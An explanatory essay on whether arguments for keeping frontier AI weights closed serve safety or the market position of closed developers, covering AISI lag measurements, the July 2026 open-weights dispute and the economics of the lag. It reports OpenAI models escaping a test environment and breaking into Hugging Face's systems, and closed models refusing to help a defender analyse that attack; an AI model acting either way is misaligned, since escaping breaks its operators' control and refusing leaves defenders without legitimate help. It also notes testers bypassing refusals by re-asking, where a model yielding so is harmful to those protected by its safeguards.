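# Do safety arguments for keeping AI models closed protect the market position of leading AI firms?

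## The time-window argument and the charge against it

A trained AI model is stored as a file of numbers, called parameters or weights, that determine its output for any input. Anyone with the file and enough computing power can run the model. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google keep their strongest models closed, which means that they do not publish the parameters and customers can use the models only through the company's own service or licensed hosts. Moonshot, Z.ai and DeepSeek in China, and Amazon in the United States with its Ergo model, have published the parameters of theirs. Anyone can download, run and modify these open-weight models.

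"Open-weight" is a weaker standard than "open source". Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the account of training data that the standard definition of open source requires. People get the finished model without the means to rebuild it.

One argument against releasing the weights of the most capable AI models, or at least against releasing them early, is that keeping them closed gives others time to prepare. Frontier developers, the companies that train models at or near the highest capability of the day, reach a new capability first, and open-weight models match it some months later. In those months, software makers can fix flaws and governments can make plans. Critics reply that the companies making this argument sell closed models and gain when free alternatives arrive late, and that the talk of safety mainly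 protects their market position.

### What a release gives up

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests advanced models for dangerous abilities. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, begins by describing the benefits of open weights. Users can host a model privately without sending data to its maker, adapt it to their own task, pay only for computing, and rely on a version that no provider can alter or retire. Some safety research also needs the weights, including part of AISI's own.

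The same access removes most of a developer's controls over misuse. The developer of a closed model can monitor its use, screen requests automatically, ban accounts, fix safeguards that people have bypassed and, as a last resort, withdraw the model. These controls depend on requests passing through systems that the developer controls. Nobody can recall copies held on private machines, and safeguards developed later will not reach them. Refusal training, which teaches the model to decline harmful requests, remains in the released weights, but AISI notes that people who hold the weights can often reverse it easily. When DeepSeek's V4-Pro refused a few hacking tasks, AISI's testers got past the refusals without reversing the training, just by asking again.

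A company that keeps its weights closed this year can still publish them next year, but it cannot recall them once they are published. That is a reason to wait when the danger is uncertain, though it does not settle how long to wait or who should decide.

### The argument step by step

The time-window argument has four premises.

1. Closed models reach dangerous capabilities before open-weight models do.
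2. Open-weight models reach the same capabilities later. The interval is the lag.
3. Defenders and governments can use the lag to make a capability less harmful by the time it spreads.
4. Keeping the lag, or lengthening it, is worth the cost in delayed benefits and weaker competition.

AISI calls the interval "preparation time" for defenders who have access to the best closed systems. A hospital without that access gets the warning but cannot use those systems to prepare. The institute considered the matter urgent because two closed models of April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, showed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability since its tests began. It advised organisations to invest in basic security and AI-assisted defence, but did not ask anyone to delay a release. A reader can accept AISI's measurements without accepting that a longer lag's benefits outweigh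 its drawbacks.

The idea is older than AISI's study. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) argued that controlling which AI systems get built and how they spread becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows, and that such control blocks useful applications along with harmful ones. They proposed complementing it with adaptation, by which they meant reducing the expected harm from a given capability at a given level of spread.

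Helen Toner's *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* calls the interval an "adaptation buffer", a limited period in which people know what bad actors will soon be able to do with AI and can still prepare for it. Toner, a policy researcher and former member of OpenAI's board, was answering a proposal by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang to keep the most misusable AI out of malicious hands, which Toner read as a plan to do so indefinitely. Toner objects that although training the best model of the day keeps getting more expensive, matching any fixed level of performance quickly gets cheaper. *Open-weight models*, the research group Epoch AI's running list of its own measurements, includes an August 2025 finding that models small enough for consumer hardware match the frontier within a year or less. A ban on a fixed capability would therefore have to cover more people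 and smaller machines every year. Toner compares this to a world in which a nuclear weapon needed less and less uranium, until inspectors had to watch everyone with a large plot of land. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University likewise points out that AI has no physical bottleneck like the enriched uranium in nuclear controls.

Toner favours short delays and sees value in the existing practice of keeping frontier models private while open equivalents follow months or years later. Forecasting a capability earlier can also lengthen the buffer, without delaying anyone's release. According to Toner, the buffer for models that help novices make known pathogens had already begun. Toner doubts that this approach would be enough if AI advanced very quickly, and does not offer it as an answer to AI systems escaping human control.

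### How long the lag is

AISI measured the lag in hacking ability with two kinds of test. The first was a set of 70 narrow tasks in areas such as cryptography and finding software flaws, with difficulty ranging from the level of a technically minded novice to that of someone with ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task. The second was a small group of simulated networks that a model had to attack from start to finish on its own. One network, The Last Ones, imitates a company network of about 20 machines and takes 32 steps to complete. AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours.

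Z.ai's GLM-5.2, an open-weight model released in June 2026, did about as well on the narrow tasks as the best closed models of February, a lag of four months. On the simulated networks, it got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, a lag of nearly seven months. AISI therefore put the lag at 4 to 7 months, down from the 6 to 10 months it had found through most of 2025. AISI is less confident in the network result, which comes from fewer tests, and the networks had no active defenders. AISI also made no special effort to get the best performance from the open-weight models, so the true lag may be slightly shorter.

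The US counterpart of AISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), also judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model at hacking when it came out, but still significantly behind the strongest closed American models. Within weeks, Moonshot released a better open-weight model, Kimi K3. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 reached step 17 of The Last Ones on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. The two institutes also gave K3 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine to turn into attacks. K3 never managed to run code of the attacker's choice, the most serious outcome, while the best closed models did so about 20 times. However, K3's safeguards did not stop it from attacking the network, and one of its ten attempts went all the way through, so its average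 matters less if an attacker can make many attempts.

*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Lee and Barry, 2026) gives the main estimate for autumn 2026 of how far open-weight models lag closed ones in hacking, using Epoch AI's combined index of cybersecurity tests. Estimates of the general lag tend to be shorter. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, by the machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka (2026), finds the first day on which a publicly available closed model had reached the same score as each major open-weight model on a broad index. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) averages the lag over the first months of the year, and Mozilla fitted a curve to the length of task that each kind of model can complete.

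| Measurement | Capability | Open-weight model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.2 | 4 to 7 months |
| Lee and Barry, October 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| Edwards and Emberson, May 2026 | General | Average of the most capable | 4 months |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Length of task | Fitted trend | About 4.4 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 days at release, 93 days by December 3 |
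| Raschka, December 2026 | General | Amazon Ergo | 175 days at release |

Kimi K3.1 Pro has two figures because the lag grows by a day every day until the next open-weight release. AISI's figure is for a model at its release, while Lee and Barry's is for October, some weeks after GLM-5.3 came out. This difference in timing may partly explain why their figures differ, and it makes it hard to tell whether the lag in hacking is still shrinking. On general ability, Epoch AI found a lag of about three months in October 2025 and four in May 2026, which gives no sign that this lag is shrinking.

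All these measurements also cover only closed models that open-weight models have already matched, so they cannot show when today's best will be matched. AISI warned that its result did not predict how soon open-weight models would repeat the jumps of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report scores on the cybersecurity index of 160 for GLM-5.3, 162 for GPT-5.5 and 165 for Mythos Preview. If those scores are right (some come from only a few tests), open-weight models had still not caught up after about six months. The lag may also be longer than measured because, as Raschka notes, labs may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, though outside defenders get little use out of that extra time.

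A developer can also release an open model that is close behind the frontier in most abilities but further behind in dangerous ones. According to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026), Moonshot reduced the hacking ability of Kimi K3.1 Pro before it published the weights. This can help somewhat if the goal is to have open models but also more time before dangerous abilities become openly available.

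### Whether defenders use the time

Ee and Kraprayoon (2026), in *Beyond Glasswing*, compare restricted access to a Covid lockdown, which gains time that is worth little unless somebody makes and distributes a vaccine. China suppressed the virus within its borders for two years and then suffered a wave of deaths, because its vaccines were weaker and too few of its elderly had taken them. In software, developers have to test each fix to make sure it breaks nothing else, and administrators have to install it while keeping their systems running. Hospitals, utilities and ports chronically underinvest in security and compete for staff with banks that pay more. Ee and Kraprayoon expect much of the time to be wasted unless governments pay for tools that these organizations can use and for engineers to install them.

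The record so far is mixed. In June 2026, leaders of the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, warned that AI was months away from dramatically accelerating cyber threats. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reported that infighting in Washington and confusion over how to measure the risk were slowing preparations. Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026) found in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* that an open-weight model could work out an attack from a published fix before users had received the update. The time window therefore has to last until the fix reaches users, which can be well after the flaw is found.

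Some people doubt that the window mattered much. Nathan Lambert, an advocate of open models, had claimed that if the weights of Mythos had got out in April, the world would have been more or less fine, with more incidents but no step change. This is a claim about marginal risk, the risk a release adds to what people can already do with existing tools. Lambert's evidence was that GLM-5.3, which Lambert considered to be in Mythos's class, had been public for over a month and little had visibly changed. A run of critical vulnerability disclosures, nicknamed Black October, followed. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026), published a few weeks after the claim, Lambert largely stood by it but admitted to being nervous about it and no longer thought "fine" was the right word.

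GLM-5.3 is a poor test of the claim, though, because its weights came out months after Mythos, and some defenders had been using Mythos in the meantime to find and fix flaws. Lambert would expect a quiet first month, but so would someone who thinks the window gave defenders enough time to fix flaws. Deciding between these explanations would require knowing how many of the flaws that GLM-5.3 can find had already been fixed when it came out.

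### Three policies that rest on the same argument

A frontier developer may use the time-window argument to explain why it keeps its own model closed, a decision that doesn't bind anyone else. Because keeping the model closed is also how such a company makes money, one can infer little about its reasons from the decision.

Managed access means giving a capability to vetted users, such as security teams, before any wider release. Anthropic did this with Mythos in April 2026 under the name Project Glasswing. The company delays some sales, while defenders get advance warning of the capability and can use it themselves. Ee and Kraprayoon support the practice but say it delays useful products, makes it hard for outsiders to check the developer's claims about its model, and creates a divide between those with access and those without.

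Legal limits on other people's releases go much further. A law might forbid publishing weights above some level of capability, or impose a waiting period. According to Mozilla's report, Washington debated a ban in the summer of 2026 and declined it. The White House had a voluntary framework for reviewing certain closed frontier models for cyber risk, but it reportedly did not cover open-source models, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. The charge of self-interest is strongest against legal limits, because the burden would fall on the competitors of the company asking for them. On Raschka's figures, the best American open-weight model is about three months behind the best Chinese one. A rule that bound only American developers would therefore not change the lag between closed and open models, but it would still remove some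 of the closed firms' competition at home.

### What the charge asserts

The charge bundles together three claims, and they need different evidence.

The first part of the charge is that the speakers are moved by profit. To show this, it would help to know what they did when safety and profit conflicted, what they asked legislators for in private, and whether they held the same view before they had anything to sell. A hidden motive also need not be financial. Toner suspects that many advocates of nonproliferation talk about hackers and terrorists because their real worry, a takeover by AI, sounds less respectable.

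The charge is also that closed developers would profit from the policy. Whether they would doesn't depend on their sincerity, and the evidence for it is economic. An obvious reason to suspect it is that the open-weight models in AISI's tests cost much less to run than the closed models they matched. A rule that delays cheaper rivals would add to a closed developer's moat, the business term for anything that protects a firm's profits from competitors.

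People who make the charge also say or imply that the argument is therefore unsound. Only evidence about its four premises can show that. The lag AISI measured would be the same even if every closed developer doubled its revenue by citing it. Motive matters more where the public has to take a seller's word. In announcing Glasswing, Anthropic warned that the fallout from the spread of such capabilities "could be severe", and it gains if the audience believes this. AISI, which sells no models, has tested Mythos, so the public has more than Anthropic's word on what it can do. How much damage would follow if everyone had such a model is a forecast, so listeners have more reason to ask who is making it.

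## What open-source advocates say, and how the closed developers answer

Since at least 2023, critics have accused leading AI companies of talking about danger to hold back cheaper rivals. That summer, a group of researchers, many connected to OpenAI or Google, published a white paper that called for safety standards and licences for the most capable models. Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI teaching group fast.ai, responded in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023).

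Howard compared a capable model to a computer or a pen, a general-purpose tool that nobody can guarantee will never do harm. A regulator who wants that guarantee has to limit people to a restricted service built on the model. The companies running the service still have the full model, and if AI becomes as powerful as the researchers feared, that difference in power is itself a danger. Some people would steal the model, and others would work their way into the companies and agencies that control it. Licensing would add to the problem, because a newcomer would need permission to build anything as good as the best existing model. Howard warned that this opened a path to regulatory capture, in which an industry steers its regulation away from the public interest and toward its own. Howard preferred to regulate what people do with models, and to make companies disclose when they connect AI to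 sensitive infrastructure.

Howard points out the white paper's corporate connections, but his argument would work just as well if everyone who wrote the paper were sincere, and it gets stronger the more dangerous AI turns out to be. It is weaker against a delay of a few months, since everyone else gets the same capability soon afterwards. It still has some force in that case, because the closed developers would always have the newest model, and Howard expected people with full access to a strong model to build the next one faster.

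In October 2023 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, wrote on X that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic were attempting regulatory capture of the AI industry. Meta had its own stake in the matter, since it was giving away the weights of its Llama models. The same month, Andrew Ng, who co-founded the research team Google Brain, told the Australian Financial Review that some large technology companies were stirring up fear of human extinction because they did not want to compete with open source. In June 2026 *Open Platforms Beat Power Plays*, a letter on the site of Ng's company DeepLearning.AI, complained that the US government and Anthropic had both just shown that they could restrict what other people do with frontier models.

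### Kimi K3 and the talk of a ban

Albergotti (2026) reported on July 15, in *Washington confronts China's open-source models*, that talk of a White House move on Chinese open-weight models had been going around Washington for weeks. Moonshot released Kimi K3 the next day. K3 scored 57.1 on a widely used index of general ability, against 59.9 for the leader, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, according to the venture capital firm Wing's *Kimi* (2026). Customers could use K3 at once, but Moonshot promised the weights only for July 27 (Axios, *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results*, 2026), so K3 was in practice a closed model for the first eleven days of the argument.

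On July 20, Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reported that parts of the administration wanted to revive earlier attempts to restrict such models. The Commerce Department had considered putting Chinese labs on its Entity List, which would effectively cut off American access without a licence, and had circulated draft supply-chain rules aimed at Chinese open models. Officials elsewhere had considered issuing an official warning and making companies that host Chinese models liable for any breach. Colleagues who favoured light regulation had blocked all four ideas, but some of those colleagues had since left. One source close to the administration also said that leading AI labs or their allies approached it every three to five months with an idea for banning open-source models. This is some of the most direct evidence for the charge, but it is weak because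 the source is anonymous, the labs are unnamed, and a lab's ally may not speak for the lab.

Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who had become OpenAI's head of strategic futures, wrote on X that open-weight models are "inherently decelerationist". *Open Models, Closed Minds* (Truth on the Market, 2026) explains the claim as meaning that open weights discourage investment in frontier models. A company has less reason to spend billions on training if a free model that is nearly as good comes out before it has earned the money back. Ball also predicted that the administration would create "large amounts of regulatory risk" around Chinese open models, according to Fierce Network's *China races ahead in open AI*. Martin Casado, a partner at the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz, replied, "What a stupid thing to say."

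Read literally, the remark about regulatory risk is a forecast, not a request. But a forecast from an executive whose company would benefit can frighten customers away from Chinese models even if no rule follows. On the other hand, *Kimi K3*, from the newsletter Interconnects, describes Ball as personally supportive of open models. The economic claim is also awkward for a closed developer to combine with a safety argument, because someone who wants AI to slow down so that society can prepare might count lower investment at the frontier as a point in favour of open weights.

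David Sacks, Trump's former AI and crypto czar and by then an outside adviser, drew the harshest conclusion, writing on July 19 that the leading closed labs "want the government to eliminate their open-source competition". His opposition to restrictions extended beyond Chinese models. In June, Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026) reported that he had warned against restricting access to the most advanced American models, which are closed.

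On July 22 Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, accused Moonshot of building K3 by covert, large-scale distillation of Fable 5. Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger one. Moonshot denied the accusation. Anthropic's head of public policy, Sarah Heck, backed Kratsios and called the activity "IP theft and industrial espionage". Kratsios also said that ordinary distillation plays a vital role in open innovation, and Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) read this as groundwork for punishing Chinese companies without restricting open-weight models in general. The same day, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reported that both companies were warning policymakers about powerful open-weight models. An OpenAI spokesperson responded that Chinese advances "are not an argument against openness" and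 showed the need for a national framework, but didn't explain how it would work.

### The open letter and who signed it

Nearly 200 startups asked Trump that week not to cut off the open models they build on. Larger companies followed on July 24 with Nvidia's letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). The signatories acknowledge that open weights carry "real and distinct risks" and that nobody can control the weights after release. But they argue that attackers will use advanced AI anyway, so defenders need models of comparable ability, and that many outside researchers will find flaws that one company's staff would miss. They add that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure. Without mentioning China, they ask for more computing power for startups and researchers, shared datasets and testing tools, and no "premature restrictions" on open models.

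Accounts differ on who organized the letter. Fierce Network calls it Nvidia-organized, while Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, says that Microsoft shepherded it. Shepard (2026), in *Nvidia, Microsoft lead call for open-weight AI models after Kimi*, describes a coalition led by both companies. That account best fits the other evidence. Nvidia hosted the first version, and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, published it in his first post on X. Microsoft's chief executive also shared it, and Microsoft hosts the longer list of names.

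The number of signatories depends on the day. The first version had 25. Fierce Network counted 77 a few days later, Willison gave 235 on August 2, and Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) put the total at more than 270 on August 3. (A separate group that Nvidia launched on July 27, the Open Secure AI Alliance, later passed 230 members, which makes the two easy to mix up.)

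Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* noted that none of the letter's first 25 signatories sold access to a closed frontier model. OpenAI and Google then signed on July 25, according to *The U.S. should build open models, not ban them*, by the investment firm Foundation Capital. Anthropic had still not signed in August.

OpenAI's signature is weaker evidence of its views than it looks. The letter defends distillation as a technique but accepts "targeted legal and commercial frameworks" against unlawful copying, so a company could sign it and still ask for sanctions on Moonshot. The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions* cites a New York Times report that OpenAI and Anthropic were lobbying privately for limits on Chinese open models, even though OpenAI had signed. The Decoder's *Silicon Valley's rift over open source pushes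 back contemplated White House bans* adds that the Times relied on more than half a dozen current and former officials from government and industry, and that the Times is suing OpenAI for copyright infringement. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that week that he had taken no part in any conversation with the administration about banning Chinese open models. Forlini (2026), in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*, suggests that OpenAI also had a selfish reason to oppose a ban, because it had just had to work closely with officials before releasing a model of its own and feared a government that decides which models may be sold.

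The administration backed off. Its voluntary review framework, finished in early August, places no restrictions on open models after their release, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Axios that the White House seemed more afraid of a closed AI oligopoly than of Chinese competition. The framework did not settle what to do about the Chinese labs, and the administration could still add them to the Entity List.

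### Amodei's reply

Amodei answered the critics on July 27 in a statement on Anthropic's website. He wrote that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open-weight models and that those without dangerous capabilities were a public good.

Amodei's main fear in the statement is that an authoritarian government will build more powerful AI than the United States has and use it for military superiority or repression. This danger does not depend on whether anyone publishes the weights, and the most dangerous model might be one that China trains in secret and gives only to its army. Amodei's lesser fear is that models will be misused for cyberattacks or biological attacks, or will not behave as their makers intended. Amodei thinks open weights may be riskier in this respect, because guardrails on them are weak and nobody can withdraw them. But banning American businesses from using them would not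 help, since attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. "It would protect US AI companies from competition," Amodei wrote, "but that has never been my goal."

That sentence concedes the economic half of the charge, at least as it applies to this policy. In place of a ban, Amodei supports three measures:

- The United States should stop selling powerful chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and act against smuggling.
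- It should crack down on industrial-scale distillation.
- Every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, should go through mandatory safety testing before release. Less capable models, such as those from startups and universities, would be exempt.

Amodei agrees with the letter that open weights widen access, give customers control and strengthen competition for at least some uses, but he disagrees with it about defence. He worries that a model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a pandemic weapon, while producing and distributing a vaccine would take years even if everything went well.

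This statement does not contradict the Times's reporting, which was about limits on Chinese rivals. Amodei denies seeking a general ban on open weights, but he openly asks for penalties for Chinese companies that distil Anthropic's models.

### Whether the three measures amount to a ban

Mike Masnick replied two days later in Techdirt's *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* (2026). The title continues "It Just Wants To Ban Everything That Makes Them Good", which summarizes the article fairly. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* made the same point more neutrally, saying that Amodei wants to regulate what determines how powerful open models can become.

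Chip controls would probably do the most to hold back the best open-weight models, because those are Chinese. Masnick mostly doesn't object to them, since they are an older policy that at least isn't aimed at a business model. He seems right about the aim, because the controls would hurt a Chinese lab just as much if it kept its weights secret and wouldn't hurt an American company that published its own. They could still slow the release of open models. Kratsios alleged that Moonshot had used servers in Thailand with advanced Nvidia chips, so stricter enforcement might have delayed K3 in particular. Amodei counts slower training of models beyond the reach of US law as an indirect benefit. In the terms of the time-window argument, chip controls lengthen the lag. Unlike a ban, they leave American businesses free to use every Chinese model that already exists.

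Masnick objects mainly to the crackdown on distillation. If testing catches dangerous capabilities however a model acquired them, Masnick argues in Techdirt, the crackdown adds nothing to safety and only hurts cheaper competitors. That would follow if every developer submitted to testing, but Amodei says testing would have to be global, including China, to be effective. Until then, an American test cannot stop Moonshot from publishing a model, while making distillation harder might delay it. Testing before release also does nothing about a model that a government never releases, which is what worries Amodei most. The crackdown therefore has a safety rationale. It is largely the time-window argument, since Amodei believes distillation can bring Chinese models to within a few months of American ones.

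Masnick's argument about who benefits is stronger. Anthropic says Chinese companies are copying its product, and it would gain from a crackdown even if the crackdown did nothing for safety. The safety benefit may also be smaller than Amodei supposes. Masnick spoke to several people who did not see how Moonshot could have distilled Fable 5 in the short time since its release, and developers dispute how much distillation contributes to open models in general.

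How close a crackdown comes to a ban depends on the penalty. If closed developers shut down fraudulent accounts and sue the people behind them, American businesses can keep using K3. If the Commerce Department puts Moonshot on the Entity List, as Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said it might, those businesses would be banned from using K3 unless they got a licence. Advocates of open models also fear that treating distillation as theft would also cover models that their makers developed independently. As Truth on the Market observes, the government was alleging fraudulent access and smuggled chips, and it can pursue both without any rule about publishing weights.

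Mandatory testing looks the most neutral of the three, since it would cover Anthropic's own models. Masnick objects that legally required tests tend to become expensive formalities that only the largest companies can afford, which would protect those companies from competition. Amodei's exemption for less capable models answers this objection for most startups. But it does not help a small company that wants to publish a model near the frontier, the kind of competitor a closed developer has most reason to fear.

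The same test could also allow a closed model and block an open one of equal ability, a problem neither of them dwells on. A closed developer whose model does badly can add monitoring and filters and try again, but the makers of an open-weight model can do much less because users can strip out its safeguards. Whether the test amounts to a ban on open models depends on the pass mark. K3 was well behind the best American models at hacking, so a test meant to catch only the most dangerous systems might have let it through. A strict pass mark would effectively ban American developers from releasing open-weight models, since they could not escape the test by being in China.

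The law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models* describes the proposals as narrower than a ban, which is accurate as they are written. Masnick's suspicion is better founded as a prediction of what the proposals could become than as a description of their current form.

### Motive, effect and risk

Critics switch between three different complaints, often within a paragraph. Sacks's complaint is mainly about motive, and so is Masnick's remark that Anthropic treats "crying wolf" as a marketing strategy. Much of the support for this claim about motive is inference. On the day of K3's launch, Axios quoted one observer's argument that AI chief executives would have little reason to lobby against open-weight models unless they saw them as a serious competitive threat. But a chief executive who thought the models were dangerous would also have reason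 to lobby against them, so the motive cannot be determined from the lobbying alone.

Some evidence, however, counts against the idea that frightening people is always good for Anthropic's sales. A Financial Times analysis, carried in Ars Technica's *How Anthropic may have talked itself into an AI export ban* (2026), found that about five in every 1,000 words in Anthropic's public statements in 2026 concerned risk, regulation or restrictions, compared with 0.6 for OpenAI. In June, the US government barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's newest models, and critics accused the company of having helped to bring this about with its warnings. This does not prove that the warnings were sincere, since Anthropic may have misjudged how officials would react.

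Some critics object to the effects of restrictions, whatever the intent behind them. Howard does so in his essay, as does Masnick, who worries about the cost of testing. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former White House technology adviser, told Axios that losing the Chinese models would be a "big problem for doing research". Masnick also expects that American restrictions would lead the rest of the world to build on non-American models. The closed developers have the least to say against these objections, and Amodei agrees with the critics about a ban.

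Finally, open-source advocates argue that the risk is small, or that openness reduces it. Masnick says that Amodei offers little beyond fear-mongering to show that AI differs from ordinary software, where openness has helped people fix flaws sooner. The letter's signatories argue more cautiously that openness may make AI safer on balance. Their best example is an accident in July, when OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack, closed models refused to help because they could not tell a defender from an attacker. Hugging Face instead ran GLM-5.2, an open model, on its own machines and reconstructed more than 17,000 actions from the attack.

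The episode shows that closed models can cause harm and that defenders sometimes need a model they can run themselves. It is much weaker evidence that defenders need the newest capabilities in open form. GLM-5.2 was good enough despite being months behind the frontier, and a closed developer could have helped by giving Hugging Face a version that did not refuse. In *The Once And Future Fable #5*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, objects more generally to relying on open models for defence. He argues that defenders need a better model than the attackers have, and need it first, whereas open release can at most put the two sides on equal terms. This is the time-window argument, which the letter does not address directly. Its signatories assume that attackers already have advanced AI, which may be true of a foreign intelligence service but is less obviously true of an ordinary criminal.

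### What the signatories gain

Christopher Padilla, a former Commerce Department official, called the dispute a "cage fight over the future of the AI industry" and thought it was mostly about money and market power. The computer scientist Yoav Artzi also sees self-interest on all sides, and complains in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions* (2026) that it has kept the discussion shallow.

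Nvidia sells chips, and every additional model that people want to run creates demand for them. According to Semafor's *Kimi K3 threatens AI business models* (2026), running the most capable version of K3 takes a cluster of Nvidia processors that costs millions, so Semafor thought K3 was good news for Nvidia's shareholders. Forlini adds that OpenAI and Anthropic, two of Nvidia's big customers, want to depend on it less and build their own chips, so the companies that run open models could one day matter more to Nvidia.

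Microsoft and Google sell access to open models through their cloud services, and Google also publishes a family of its own, Gemma. Meta, Mistral and Hugging Face build or host open models, as The Next Web's *The AI giants just broke with OpenAI and Anthropic on open weights* points out. Replit, which sells a coding tool built on other companies' models, gets lower prices and more control. Its president told Forlini that Chinese models could "apply some price pressure", which everyone in the business would welcome. Investors such as Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator, both signatories, back many startups in Replit's position. (Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the former, had argued in 2023 that sincere worriers about AI give cover to companies seeking protection.)

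Wing, a venture investor, estimates that closed developers earn a gross margin above 80 percent on the access they sell to programmers, while companies serving open models earn 40 to 45 percent. If spending on running models reaches $250 billion in 2030, a 35-point gap in margins would amount to about $90 billion a year, which Wing expects to move from the developers of models to the companies that provide computing and serve the models. This is a guess about a market four years away, and it probably overstates what the signatories would collect, because a good part of the reduction in margins would go to customers as lower prices.

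Not every signatory fits the pattern. The Linux Foundation and EleutherAI are non-profits, and OpenAI signed against what looks like its own commercial interest. Still, Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) was right that a company's business model helps predict its position. An omission from the letter is also consistent with this. The signatories ask for wider access to computing power but don't mention selling chips to China, where Amodei's first measure would reduce Nvidia's sales.

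## What leading firms gain from a longer lag

Closed developers have the opposite interest from most of the letter's signatories. Until an open-weight model matches a closed one, customers who want that level of capability have to buy it from a closed developer. Defenders are supposed to use those same months to prepare. How much the months are worth to a closed developer depends on how many customers would switch to an open-weight model once it caught up, and on how much profit the developer would lose as a result.

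### What buyers pay for equal models

AISI compared the cost of its hacking tests on closed models and on the open-weight models that later matched them. On tasks that both models in a pair solved every time, Claude Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12, while Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro cost $0.28. On the long simulated attacks, Opus 4.6 cost roughly $85 per run and GLM-5.2 roughly $46, a smaller relative gap. AISI used the developers' advertised prices but ran the open-weight models through other hosts, so actual computing costs may differ.

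A closed developer doesn't keep the whole difference as profit, because its prices also have to pay for research and training. Artzi notes that if the claims about distillation are true, open models are largely "hitchhiking on bills paid by the closed camp", and that the Chinese state probably subsidises some of their makers. This bears on whether closed developers deserve their higher prices, but it doesn't change their incentive, since they lose the money when a customer leaves, whatever they would have spent it on.

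Frank Nagle and Daniel Yue estimated how much buyers could save by switching to open models. They studied OpenRouter, a site that lets users switch between models from many providers, from May to September 2025. According to Conffab's *AI open models have benefits. So why aren’t they more widely used?*, which reposts part of an article on the study, open models reached about 90% of the performance of closed ones at release and cost 87% less to run. Moving demand to open models wherever that made sense would have cut average spending by more than 70%, or about $25 billion a year across the market. That total is uncertain because OpenRouter handles only about 1% of the world's spending on running models.

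Most buyers still chose closed models despite the higher price. Closed models processed close to 80% of the tokens (the small units of text by which developers charge) on OpenRouter and collected nearly 96% of the revenue, MIT Sloan reports. Those shares imply that a token from a closed model cost about six times as much on average as one from an open model. OpenRouter's users are more willing than most to try open models, so the closed share was probably higher elsewhere.

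Usage on the site has since shifted heavily toward open-weight models, which account for 69.1% of tokens in a later snapshot from *The Thriving Ecosystem of Open Models*, a post on an investor's blog. If closed tokens still cost six times as much as open ones, closed developers would be collecting about 73% of the revenue. People who can switch models in a minute have evidently begun to switch, but the customers who left closed models may not have been the ones who paid most.

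### What one month is worth

A simple formula gives the profit that a closed developer gains from a longer lag:

*gain = monthly revenue × share of revenue lost when an open-weight model catches up × profit margin on that revenue × months added*

Anthropic is the easiest company to make this estimate for, because it had to publish its accounts before selling shares. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the company's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16,956 million, or nearly $5.7 billion a month. If Anthropic lost 10% of its revenue when an open-weight model caught up, and half of the lost revenue would have been profit, one extra month of lag would be worth about $280 million, and six extra months about $1.7 billion. Two extra months would bring in about as much as Anthropic's operating loss for the whole quarter, which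 was $567 million.

The 10% and 50% are guesses, and the result depends heavily on them. The table gives the value of one month under other assumptions.

| Share of revenue lost | 30% margin | 50% margin | 80% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | $34 million | $57 million | $91 million |
| 10% | $170 million | $283 million | $453 million |
| 30% | $510 million | $850 million | $1,360 million |

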